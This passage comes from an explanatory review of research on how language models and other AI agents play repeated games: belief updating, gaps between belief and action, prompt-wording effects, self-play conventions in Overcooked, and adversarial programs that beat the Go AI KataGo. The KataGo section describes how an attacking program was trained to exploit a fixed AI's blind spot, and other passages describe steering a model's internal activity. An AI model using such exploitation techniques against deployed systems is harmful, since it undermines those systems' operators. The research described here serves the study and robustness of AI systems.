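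Yet in a version of the test that always included the payoffs, Llama chose a best response in 94 per cent of the hardest games and Qwen3 in 86 per cent, more often than in the easiest ones. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have responded directly to the history and payoffs, without identifying the opponent's type. The scoring may also have raised these rates. In the paper's example of the hardest version, if the opponent plays its equilibrium strategy, A and B both earn 6.37 points against the first type and 6.14 against the second. Either answer is a best response in such a game, so a high rate need not mean that the model worked out which action to choose.

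### Updating over many rounds

Sobotka and colleagues then compared the change in a model's odds after each round with the change required by Bayes' theorem. They used the logarithm of the odds, which turns multiplication into addition. In the example above, each A should add log 2 = 0.69 and each B should subtract log 3 = 1.10. A correlation of 1 between the actual and correct changes means that they rise and fall together. The slope of the line relating them shows whether the actual changes are the right size.

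The decoded beliefs followed Bayes' theorem well at first, but in the repeated games the correlation fell to less than half its initial value by round 10. In Llama, the slope was about 1 in the early rounds and then dropped below 1, so the model increasingly under-reacted to new moves. The models' stated beliefs followed Bayes' theorem less closely than the decoded ones at the start, and they also got worse. Stated beliefs also worsened in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but more slowly.

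Under-reaction makes an agent slower to change its mind. Suppose the opponent in the example plays A three times, which makes the odds 8 to 1 for type 1. Two B's should then bring the odds down to 8 to 9, and the agent should switch to B. If each update is only half the correct size on the logarithmic scale, the agent needs four B's to reach those odds. The delay does little harm if the opponent never changes strategy and the early rounds were typical, since the agent's first conclusion is then usually right. It matters more if an opponent changes strategy mid-game, which the opponents in these experiments never did.

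Sobotka and colleagues also tested Llama's memory by training probes to recover each of the opponent's past moves from the model's internal activity in round 15. The first and last moves were the easiest to recover, and the middle ones were the hardest. They warn that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating at the start and the end and defecting in between. They did not test such an opponent, and how easily a probe recovers a move doesn't show how much that move affects Llama's next choice.

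In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B about its opponent's cards in two-player poker and found worse updating. They compared 1,084 of the model's stated beliefs with two calculations, one based only on the cards and one that also took the opponent's actions into account. The beliefs were slightly closer to the first, as if the model had partly ignored how the opponent played. The difference was only 0.014, on a scale from 0 to at most 1.

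Ilanyan and Jain also found that the model gave weak hands a probability of 17 per cent when the correct figure was 66 per cent. It changed its beliefs as the hand went on, but by three to six times too much, and the changes had a correlation of only about 0.06 with the correct ones, so the evidence accounts for less than half of one per cent of the variation in the updates. They describe the updates as nearly fixed in size, meaning that a weak clue moved the model about as much as a strong one.

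Llama's late updates in the repeated games were too small for the strength of the evidence, and its updates in poker were too large. The two results come from different tasks and different measurements, with probes used in the repeated games and the model's text output used in poker.

### The belief-action gap

A good estimate helps only if the agent acts on it. Sobotka and colleagues calculated what each model would have earned in 1,000 repeated games with random payoffs if it had played the best response to its own decoded belief. Doing so would have raised the expected payoff of each of the three models in about 95 per cent of games.

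The size of the loss is clearest for Llama 3.1 70B. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the best response to the opponent's true probabilities scores 100, Llama's own play scored 34.4. The best response to its decoded belief would have closed 96.2 per cent of the remaining gap, for a score of 97.5. Nearly all of the loss therefore arose after a good estimate of the opponent's probabilities was available.

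The figure of 95 per cent comes from the main comparison, which used the probabilities that a model gave to each letter. A model that gave the better action a probability of 0.9 would still have gained by raising it to 1, so that game counts as an improvement. The figure therefore doesn't mean that the models chose the wrong action in 95 per cent of games. Sobotka and colleagues report that their conclusion also holds when they use only the model's most likely answer.

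Some of the loss may have come from failing to compare payoffs rather than from wrong beliefs about the opponent. When payoffs are drawn at random, about half of all games have one action that is better whatever the opponent does. The example prompt in the paper describes such a game, in which B earns 9.6 instead of 4.2 if the opponent plays A, and 7.9 instead of 4.4 if the opponent plays B. A model that chooses A in this game has failed to compare the payoffs, and more accurate beliefs about the opponent wouldn't help. Separate results for games with and without such an action would show how much of the loss comes from each failure.

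### A preference for the letter A

One cause of the gap was a bias toward particular action names. Llama often gave the best response to the decoded belief a probability above 0.9 when that response was A, but a much lower and more variable probability when it was B. Llama still favoured A when Sobotka and colleagues listed B first, so the order of the options did not cause the preference. GPT-5.4 mini, which answered without written reasoning, tended to favour B instead. Models that reasoned before answering mostly avoided the bias.

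Unlike frequency bias, a preference for a letter doesn't depend on the history, so it can produce an unconditional strategy from the first round. An agent that prefers the letter A looks generous if A stands for cooperation and selfish if it stands for defection. An experimenter can detect this preference by running the same games with the letters swapped.

### Changing the belief from outside

Sobotka and colleagues also tested whether the activity their probes detected affects the model's choices. A probe's weights define a direction in the model's internal activity. Researchers can add a multiple of that direction while the model runs, a technique called activation steering, to shift the decoded belief towards a different kind of opponent without changing the prompt. If the model relies on this belief, its choices should shift to those it makes when the opponent really plays that way.

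In the repeated games, steering moved the models' choices closer to this target in around 70 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. In poker, steering gpt-oss did no better than chance. Steering also did no better than chance in The Chameleon, but the method for reading the models' beliefs had already worked poorly in that game.

Sobotka and colleagues caution that these weak effects don't show where the failure occurs. The model may have an accurate belief but translate it poorly into an action, or its choice may depend on a richer pattern of activity that the probe captures only in part. They argue that in either case an accurate estimate was available and the model did not make full use of it. The payoff comparison, which involves no steering, supports this argument, but it doesn't establish that the model "believed" one thing and did another the way a person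 might.

They also wrote the decoded beliefs into the prompt. This changed the models' choices considerably and reduced their preference for A, but it did not consistently raise payoffs. Evidently, a model can be given an accurate estimate in plain words and still choose badly. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) describes a similar problem in two other forms of poker, where models gave plausible strategic reasons but did not consistently act on them.

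### A newer model

Outside researchers can't probe GPT-5.4 mini because OpenAI does not publish its weights, so Sobotka and colleagues compared its play with the best response to the belief it stated. In games with two actions, the best response would have earned more than the model's play in only 8.5 per cent of cases, so little gap remained between its stated belief and its actions. The three open models failed this test even when it used their stated beliefs. GPT-5.4 mini's share rose to 28.1 per cent in games with three actions.

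The model's preference for B may explain part of what remained in the two-action games. These results come from 300 games of each kind, and the payoff comparison did not include GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Evidently, a model that acts well on its beliefs in the simplest games can still fail to do so when it has one more option to compare.

### GPT-4 and the alternating partner

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had already found a gap between prediction and action in GPT-4. They used the Battle of the Sexes, a coordination game in which two people want to meet but each prefers a different place. The prompt called the options J and F. With GPT-4's payoff first, the game was:

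| | Partner chooses J | Partner chooses F |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4 chooses J** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **GPT-4 chooses F** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

People who play this game repeatedly often take turns, so Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a script that alternated between the two options for ten rounds. The script started with J, the option that earned GPT-4 more points when both players chose it. GPT-4 chose J in every round, so the players' choices matched in only five rounds and GPT-4 earned 5 × 10 = 50 points. If it had alternated with the script, it would have earned 5 × 10 + 5 × 7 = 85.

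The usual measure of external regret would not show this failure. Choosing J throughout earns 50 points against this partner and choosing F throughout earns 35, so J was the best single action and GPT-4's external regret was zero. The 35 points GPT-4 missed count as regret only if the comparison includes strategies that change from round to round.

GPT-4 did not always choose J. Against a partner that always chose F, it also chose F in six of the ten rounds. When Akata and colleagues gradually changed the payoffs until F became its preferred option, it switched to choosing F in every round against the alternating partner. It responded to the payoffs in the prompt and to a partner that never changed its choice, but not to one that took turns. The result was the same with new labels, a different order of options and two cover stories.

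To find out whether GPT-4 had noticed the pattern, Akata and colleagues asked it to predict the partner's next move. It predicted correctly from round 5 when it was playing the game, and from round 3 when it was observing the same kind of game from outside. So by round 5 it could have known when the partner would choose F.

Insisting on J could be defended as a strategy that might persuade a human partner to stop alternating, which would earn GPT-4 10 points in every round. But this partner never gave in, and the game was limited to ten rounds under the prompt. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have worked out the pattern only when asked for a prediction. If so, it failed to form the belief before it chose. Both explanations fit the finding that GPT-4 began to alternate when it had to predict first.

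In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, GPT-4 did act on information about its partner. It stopped cooperating for good with a partner that defected once and then always cooperated. When Akata and colleagues told it in advance exactly what this partner would do, it defected in every round. With their payoffs, that earns GPT-4 the most points possible, 95 over ten rounds compared with 72 for steady cooperation, although the partner does badly.

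### An argument that play should converge

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) presents a more optimistic result. Kang proves that agents with certain abilities eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy. The agents need no extra training for this, which is what "zero-shot" means here.

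The proof builds on a theorem that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer published in 1993. They considered players who update their beliefs by Bayes' theorem and always play an exact best response. If no player's initial beliefs rule out what actually happens, the players' forecasts become accurate and their play approaches an equilibrium. Each player has something stable to learn even though the opponent is also learning, because the opponent's way of learning is itself a fixed strategy in the formal sense.

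Kang accepts that language models don't play exact best responses. One of the papers Kang cites for this, *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (2026), asks models to estimate the probability that a patient has a condition and to answer yes or no, or abstain. It tests whether any rational agent could hold those beliefs and make those decisions. For example, a model that answered "yes" at 30 per cent and "no" at 60 per cent, with the same penalties for errors in both cases, would fail. Kang summarises the result as systematic incoherence between beliefs and decisions.

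Kang therefore assumes a weaker rule. The agent draws one possible opponent strategy at random, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is, and plays the best response to that strategy. In the opening example, with odds of 4 to 3, the agent assumes type 1 with probability 4/7 and chooses A, and otherwise assumes type 2 and chooses B. This rule earns an average of 1.20 points, slightly less than the 1.26 from always choosing A.

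Kang proves that, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the loss from this rule is at most the probability that two independent draws would give different strategies. If the odds between two strategies are 4 to 3, this bound is 1 − (4/7)² − (3/7)² ≈ 0.49. If the odds are 99 to 1, it is about 0.02. The loss approaches zero as the agent becomes sure of its opponent's strategy.

The proof requires the following:

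- **Belief updating.** Each agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' theorem.
- **A list of strategies.** Each agent considers a finite list of possible opponent strategies, and the true one is on it. Every strategy on the list gives every action at least some minimum probability.
- **Distinguishable strategies.** The wrong strategies keep making different predictions from the true one in the course of actual play.
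- **Best responses.** The agent correctly works out the best response to the strategy it has drawn, including the effect on future rounds.
- **A suitable game.** The proof excludes a class of games that, roughly speaking, have no equilibrium in fixed actions, such as rock-paper-scissors.

### The assumptions against the evidence

An agent can still learn when its updates depart from Bayes' theorem, as the measured ones do. If its updates have the right direction but are always half the correct size, it still becomes sure of the true strategy, but later. Llama's late updates in the repeated games were mostly of this kind. Llama would not be guaranteed to learn the true strategy if the size of its updates kept shrinking, or if they were as loosely related to the evidence as in Ilanyan and Jain's poker games. The proof concerns endless play, so the updates after many rounds matter most, and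 the correlation was lowest in those rounds.

The list of strategies is hard to provide when the opponent is another language model, because it would have to include that model's full response to every possible history. A few familiar rules such as tit-for-tat would not be enough. The strategies must also be distinguishable in actual play, but "always cooperate" and tit-for-tat look the same while both players cooperate. The sampling rule can help here, because an agent that draws "always cooperate" as its guess about the opponent will defect and then see whether the opponent retaliates. Against grim trigger, however, this test permanently ends the opponent's cooperation.

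The minimum probability is also hard to maintain. An agent that has become sure of its opponent plays its best response almost every time, so the probability of its other actions falls below any fixed minimum. Kang suggests adding a small chance of random moves, but agents that make them follow the assumed rule only approximately.

The preference for the letter A conflicts most directly with the idea that models sample from their beliefs. An agent that follows Kang's rule chooses the best action with a probability that depends on its beliefs and the payoffs. Renaming the action changes neither, so it should not affect the choice, but it did in Llama. Reasoning models mostly lacked this bias and updated better over time, so they come closer to meeting the assumptions.

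Kang's own experiments show how much depends on the step from belief to action. Two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B played five games for 200 rounds, with 20 runs per game. In one condition, the model chose an action directly from the rules and history. In the other, it named a likely opponent strategy, and the procedure then simulated future rounds to find the best reply among a limited set of strategies. Kang counted how often both players' actions in rounds 161 to 180 matched some equilibrium. In a second experiment, the prompt told both copies to expect a particular cooperative strategy from each other, and only that equilibrium counted. The figures are percentages:

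| Game | Any equilibrium: direct choice | Any equilibrium: with simulation | Cooperative equilibrium: direct choice | Cooperative equilibrium: with simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | 60.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 92.5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 60.0 | 87.8 | 0.0 | 98.0 |
| Shops choosing when to run promotions | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 94.8 |
| Helper and recipient | 64.5 | 97.2 | 0.0 | 93.3 |
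| Seller and buyer | 0.0 | 89.8 | 0.0 | 93.5 |

The model that chose directly often missed equilibrium even after 160 rounds, although Kang concludes that AI agents "naturally exhibit such reasoning patterns". The procedure that succeeded compared the payoffs for the model, which is the step where Sobotka and colleagues found the largest losses. The procedure was less reliable when the agents had to learn the payoffs from noisy results, but the cooperative equilibrium still appeared in 71 to 98 per cent of late rounds, compared with at most 5 per cent for direct choice. These results support adding such a procedure to a model more than they support letting the model choose directly.

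With direct choice, the copies reached equilibrium play in 60 per cent of late rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both counted as equilibrium play, so in the other 40 per cent one copy cooperated while the other defected. With Kang's payoffs, the cooperator lost 5 points in each of these rounds, when defecting would have given it 0. One copy may have kept cooperating regardless of its losses. But two tit-for-tat players that got out of step would produce the same figure, because they would take turns exploiting each other indefinitely. A record of who cooperated in each round would distinguish the two explanations.

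Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees only an equilibrium, which may be a poor one. Two agents that defect in every round of the prisoner's dilemma are already in equilibrium. They would meet Kang's standard from the first round without having learned anything about each other.

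## Behaviour settled before the game begins

If two agents defect from the first round, before learning anything about each other, their strategies must come from outside the game. A language model's strategy can come from its training and its prompt, which describes the type of game and sometimes sets a goal. If these largely determine how the model plays, the history of the game has little further effect, even when the model reacts to individual moves.

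### Recognising the type of game

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, argues that a language model recognises the type of game, retrieves a way of playing that it learned in training, and keeps to it. A player's level, the "k" in "level-k", is the number of steps it takes in reasoning about what the others will do. Researchers often measure it with the beauty contest, in which each player names a number from 0 to 100 and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins.

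A level-0 player doesn't think about the other players and picks at random, which gives an average of 50. A level-1 player expects everyone else to pick at random, so it picks 2/3 × 50 = 33.3. A level-2 player expects level-1 opponents and picks 22.2, a level-3 player picks 14.8, and unlimited reasoning leads to 0. In a well-known experiment, people's first guesses averaged 36.7. In Teo's terms, a static player chooses a level and keeps it for the whole game, while a dynamic player revises it during the game.

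Teo tested six sizes of the open Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each size came in a base version, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests. Teo ran each version with five temperatures (which control how random the answers are), two levels of numerical precision for the parameters, and three descriptions of the game, for a total of 6 × 2 × 5 × 2 × 3 = 360 settings.

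In each setting, groups of four copies played a public goods game for ten rounds, with 20 tokens per player per round. Each token put in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, so the contributor lost 0.6 tokens and the group gained 0.6. Teo compared the results with published data on 96 people in St. Gallen, whose contributions fell by an average of 0.91 tokens per round. The models' average contributions rose by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round at every model size. Contributions fell in only a few settings, all of which used the 3-billion-parameter model and a competitive description of the game, and the steepest decline was 0.63 tokens per round.

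In a separate test, the models gave more when told that others would give more, so the previous result does not show that they ignored each other. Teo told them how much the other three players would give on average and asked for their own contribution. For each extra token the others gave on average, the 32-billion-parameter model gave 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more, depending on the temperature, which is close to the usual human range of 0.5 to 0.7. The 7-billion model gave 0.25 to 0.34 tokens more, and the 1.5-billion model gave 0.12 to 0.23 more.

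A reactive rule of this kind can produce steady or rising contributions when copies play each other. Suppose each of four copies gives 5 tokens plus half of what the others gave on average in the last round. If they all start at 10, they stay at 10. If they start at 8, they give 9 in the next round, then 9.5, and keep rising towards 10. Without the extra 5 tokens, contributions would fall from 10 to 5 to 2.5. Teo concludes that the 32-billion model has a response to other players but doesn't update it during play. The rising contributions fit that conclusion, but they also fit a model that responds in every round to partners just like itself. Distinguishing the two explanations would require scripted partners, as with o3-mini.

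The tests of how models treat the end of a game are better evidence for Teo's idea. In some prompts the game had ten rounds, and in others each round had an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another. If everyone contributes everything, each player earns 32 tokens per round. A lone free rider earns 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 once, and then 20 per round if the others stop contributing. By the earlier formula for grim trigger, cooperation can last if the chance of another round is at least (44 − 32) / (44 − 20) = 1/2, so 80 per cent is enough. The instruction-tuned 32-billion model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more in the open-ended version.

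Yet when the prompt added "This is the final round", the same model kept giving its usual amount at every temperature but one, even though each token given in the last round is a loss of 0.6. The model reacted to whether the game had a fixed end, but mostly did not react when the end came. Generosity could also explain this, since the neutral prompt did not ask the model to maximise its earnings, and people also reduce their last contribution only partly.

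The level-k label has weaker support. In the beauty contest, guesses fell as models got larger only when Teo left out two of the six sizes. The 3-billion model guessed about 0.9 at the lower precision and 44.5 at the higher one, and the 32-billion model guessed 44.44 at every temperature. Four sizes would fall into that order by chance one time in 24. The concept also fits the public goods game poorly. In a single round, a player who wants only tokens should give nothing whatever the others do, so players at every level from 1 upwards would give nothing. Matching the others' contributions is therefore not a best response.

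Lu (2025), in *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, found evidence against purely static play. The several types of language model Lu tested reasoned at levels between 0 and 1 in the beauty contest, below the usual human level, but their guesses converged in a pattern similar to people's. Teo's models played this game only once, so their guesses could not converge.

Teo also ran a version of the public goods game with punishment. The option to punish raised last-round contributions by about twelve tokens in the human data, but lowered them by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens among the instruction-tuned models. The punishment an agent received in one round had almost no correlation with the punishment it gave in the next (between −0.13 and 0.12), so the agents did not retaliate. Teo adds that the models most inclined to punish high contributors already did so in round 1, before they had any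 history to respond to. This holds for the 1.5-billion and 14-billion-parameter models, but the 7-billion-parameter model did the opposite in round 1. The software also counted every unreadable answer as no punishment.

### Strategies at different stopping probabilities

The questions that Pal and colleagues put to GPT-4o also gave them the strategies of four other models. The table gives the number of cooperative answers out of fifty in each situation:

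| Model | First round | Both cooperated | Only opponent defected | Only the model defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 |

All five models responded to the previous round, so none used an unconditional strategy. Claude Sonnet 4 played what game theorists call Forgiver, a strategy that defects only after the other player has exploited it.

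Pal and colleagues then added a sentence giving the probability that the interaction would end after each round, which was 1, 10, 20 or 50 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same answers at all four values. Llama followed grim trigger at all four, apart from two answers out of fifty after mutual defection at 10 per cent. It had not been using grim trigger before the sentence was added, so mentioning a stopping probability changed its strategy, while the number made almost no difference. GPT-4, an older model, reacted to the mention even more strongly. Pal and colleagues cite Akata and colleagues' finding that it defected in every round once its prompt gave any chance of the interaction ending, however small.

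Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 did respond to the chance of the game ending. When it rose from 1 to 50 per cent, GPT-5 went from cooperating in 43 of 50 answers to 9 after it alone had defected, and from 50 to 32 after both players had defected. Gemini cooperated less often in the first round, but the size of the drop is uncertain because one table in the supplement shows a fall from 49 to 10 and another shows a fall from 49 to 23.

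Keeping the same strategy was not a mistake for Llama, because the chance of another round never fell below one half, the minimum for sustaining cooperation under grim trigger. Claude Sonnet 4 had more reason to change. An opponent that always defects against Forgiver alternates between earning 5 points and 1 point, because Forgiver responds by defecting once, then cooperates again after mutual defection. In an endless game, this averages 3 points per round, the same as mutual cooperation. If the game can end, the defector does better because the 5 comes first. Its expected total is 301 points, compared with 300 for mutual cooperation, when each round has a 1 per cent chance of being the last, and 7.33 compared with 6 when that chance is 50 per cent.

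When the prompt described a single decision and ruled out further interaction, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and GPT-5 each defected in all fifty answers. Claude therefore distinguished a single game from a repeated one, but it treated an expected length of two rounds like one of a hundred. This resembles how the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model responded to the type of ending. Llama cooperated in all fifty answers even in the single game.

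The models also played each other, one game for each of the fifteen pairings. When the prompt announced exactly ten rounds, GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game it played, and the other four models cooperated to the end. Their cooperation in that round can't come from a wrong belief about the opponent, though it could come from a wish to be fair.

The strategies in the table can change when the prompt includes more past rounds. Pal and colleagues repeated the questions with the outcomes of the last two rounds in the prompt. With only one round in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 had always cooperated after mutual cooperation. With two, it defected in all fifty answers when both players had cooperated in the last round but the other player alone had defected in the round before.

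The fifty answers are also weaker evidence than fifty separate decisions. Pal and colleagues set the temperature to zero for four of the models and used high reasoning effort for GPT-5. At zero temperature, a model nearly always repeats its most likely answer, so it can give the same answer 50 times even when the choice was close and a small change in the wording would reverse it.

### The effect of one sentence

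Pal and colleagues tested how much the wording matters by adding one of nine sentences to the prompt. The table shows how many of each model's 250 answers were cooperative, with the five situations added together:

| Added sentence | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 113 | 100 | 177 | 190 |
| "Exploit the other agent as much as possible." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 11 |
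| "Try to get more points than the other agent." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 101 |
| "Think about winning." | 0 | 11 | 0 | 125 | 100 |
| "Maximize your own number of points." | 0 | 12 | 15 | 154 | 100 |
| "Play like a pro." | 155 | 117 | 105 | 167 | 100 |
| "Think about fair outcomes." | 200 | 248 | 203 | 201 | 199 |
| "Maximize your points, keep in mind the other's welfare." | 200 | 240 | 226 | 200 | 191 |
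| "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit." | 250 | 202 | 250 | 230 | 204 |
| "Be a saint." | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 199 |

A total of 0 or 250 means the model gave the same answer in every situation, which is an unconditional strategy. Totals in between can come from strategies that respond strongly to the opponent, such as grim trigger, which produced all of Llama's totals of 100.

Adding the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" to the prompt moved Claude Sonnet 4 to constant defection and brought Gemini and GPT-4o close to it, although every prompt already stated that the final reward was the total number of points. Constant defection is a poor way to follow this instruction in a long game. If two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 played the way they answered, each would earn 10 points over ten rounds with the sentence and 30 without it. The models may associate the wording with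 the one-round prisoner's dilemma, where defecting does maximise a player's points.

The same kind of instruction doesn't have this effect on every model. GPT-5 and Llama still cooperated in the first round and after mutual cooperation. GPT-4o mini also kept cooperating under such an instruction in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments.

The cooperative sentences could also make the models unresponsive. When the prompt asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o to collect many points without exploiting anyone, they cooperated even after the other player had exploited them. Someone who gives an agent this instruction may only want it to play fairly, but the agent also stops defending itself.

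### Conventions learned from copies

Some agents learned a game by reinforcement and never received written instructions, so a prompt can't explain their fixed habits. Many of these agents train by self-play, playing against or alongside copies of themselves. Self-play produced very strong programs for Go and other competitive games. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) tested whether it also produces good partners for people.

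The experiments used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it in a dish, and both receive 20 points for each soup. In a contest, an opponent's mistake only helps the agent. In one example, the agent expects 3 points but gets 7 because the human chooses badly. In a shared task, the same kind of surprise hurts both players. The agent begins a plan worth 8 points if both players do their part, but the human does something else and both get 1.

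Self-play makes such surprises likely because copies can settle on an arbitrary convention. Suppose two cooks carry onions around a ring-shaped kitchen and get in each other's way unless they both walk in the same direction. Either direction works equally well. If the agent happens to walk clockwise slightly more often early in training, its copy does too, so walking clockwise earns more reward and becomes more common. Eventually the agent never meets a partner coming the other way, so its training never rewards it for letting one pass.

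When self-play agents played with people, they kept colliding with the human until the human gave way. In another kitchen, the agent used only the upper pot and stood waiting for its soup while the human filled the lower one. Carroll and colleagues present these cases as impressions and did not count them, but they also measured scores. They trained another agent with the same learning algorithm, but partnered it with a program that imitated recorded human play. Sixty people each played with one type of agent in five kitchens. The agent trained with the imitation human scored higher than the self-play agent in three kitchens and about as well in the other two. Training in a population of similar agents instead of with exact copies did not solve the problem.

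The gap was smaller with real people than with imitation humans. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned the agents' habits during the game and worked around them, which the imitation humans could not do. If so, when an agent's partner can adapt, the total score understates how rigid the agent is.

They also considered another explanation, that the imitation human was less predictable and so exposed the agent to more varied situations. They thought this unlikely but did not rule it out, and suggested training a single agent on many kitchens.

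Later work supports variety in training. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), an agent that had learned several conventions scored higher with people in the ring-shaped kitchen than an expert human partner did. The convention from ordinary self-play worked well in only half of the situations where the right action depended on the convention. But varied partners may still share the same preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent that spoiled a person's plan to cook tomato soup because all its training partners had learned to make onion soup, which took fewer moves. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varied both the partners and the kitchens, and reports better coordination than earlier methods in tests that included 73 human participants.

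### A Go program that does not learn between games

KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, responds to each of its opponent's moves and searches thousands of possible continuations, but its weights don't change between games. If each game counts as one round of a repeated game, KataGo's strategy is unconditional, because earlier games have no effect on how it plays the next one.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed how badly a fixed program can lose to an opponent trained against it. They trained a second program against a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo until it found an approach that worked. It then won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting they estimate to be much stronger than the best human players. The second program loses to human amateurs, so it beat KataGo by exploiting a particular weakness, not by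 being better at Go in general. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned the approach from the program's games and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game, and its estimate fell only when it was too late to avoid losing. Examining more positions per move helped, but even at ten million per move KataGo lost 72 per cent of fifty games.

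A program can learn from such defeats only if its developers train it again. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to start 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions typical of this approach. Against one retrained version, the original attacking program won none of fifty games. Researchers then trained the attacking program further. The table shows how often successive attacking programs won, including those from Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*:

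| KataGo version | Positions examined per move | Games won by the attacking program (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before retraining | 4,096 | 97 |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47 |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65 |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56 |

Tseng and colleagues also tried a more thorough defence. They trained KataGo against the latest attacking program and then trained the attacking program against the new KataGo, nine times in all. Each time, KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95 per cent of games against the program it had trained with, but the final attacking program still won 42 per cent of games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Another attacking program, trained separately with less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the defended KataGo, won 81 per cent when KataGo examined 512. Most of these programs used what a person would easily recognise as variations on the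 original approach, so KataGo had learned to beat particular opponents but not the general approach.

With the defences in place, finding a new winning approach took more computation than it had against the undefended program, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI. Tseng and colleagues also gave KataGo a different type of neural network, and the weakness remained. They think self-play is a likely remaining cause, because an opponent that reasons the same way has the same blind spots and so never exposes them. They have not tested this by training a comparable program without self-play.

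In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone handicap, worth roughly 17 points. After a heavy defeat in the first game, Shin changed tactics and chose an opening that left KataGo less room to catch up, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). KataGo opened the third game differently from the first two, as 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports, but a program with fixed weights can vary its opening without learning anything. Shin did not rely on the weakness that Wang and colleagues had found, and three handicap games can't show that KataGo lost because it failed to adapt.

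### Does post-training make language models rigid?

After a language model's initial training on text, developers shape much of how it answers through post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and to give answers that people or automatic tests rate highly. Post-training could plausibly also give the model a lasting tendency to cooperate or defect. The differences between developers' models in Affonso's study fit this idea, but they are only a correlation.

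Teo's comparison of base and instruction-tuned models comes closer to isolating a cause, because the two versions of each model size share the same initial training. The tuned models gave more in the first round, by nearly five tokens if Teo's coefficient is a share of the 20 tokens, as its size suggests. The tuned and base models also differed in how their contributions changed over the rounds, and this difference was about as large as the effect of temperature. Teo had expected tuning to affect only the opening contribution.

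Part of the difference, however, may come from the prompt, because the tuned models were asked for a number while the base models were given an unfinished sentence to complete. The comparison also treats all of post-training as one step, so it can't show which part mattered.

Tuning may have raised contributions, but it does not seem to have made the models less responsive. The base models gave about the same amount whether or not the game had a fixed end. Only the instruction-tuned 32-billion-parameter model responded to that difference, so post-training may have made this large model more sensitive to the game it was in.

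Post-training can change how a model plays. Pal and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, describe an experiment in which Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi trained a small language model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, using rewards based on moral principles to replace selfish strategies. The experimenters considered the results promising. But because they trained the model on the game itself, the experiment doesn't establish that the general post-training of commercial models produced those models' habits in such games.

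Such tendencies are also not entirely fixed, since adding a sentence can change the answers. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 200 cooperative answers to none after one added sentence and to 250 after another, so its usual strategy is better described as a default. Post-training could have produced both the default and the tendency to abandon it when instructed. Llama's answers changed less in either direction, but we can't tell from Pal and colleagues' data whether its training was the reason.

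The Overcooked experiment provides stronger evidence about cause because Carroll and colleagues changed the training partner while keeping the learning algorithm the same. For a language model, an equivalent test would be to save copies of the model before and after each stage of post-training and have them all play the same scripted opponents with the same prompt. If one stage made the model rigid, the gap between its two conditional cooperation rates would shrink at that stage.

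## When a fixed strategy is the better choice

KataGo's fixed weights made it vulnerable to a program that trained against it. In some other games, a player gains by keeping its strategy fixed because its opponent then has to adjust.

### Commitment in the game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each chooses whether to swerve or go straight:

| | Opponent swerves | Opponent goes straight |
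|---|---|---|
| **Player swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **Player goes straight** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

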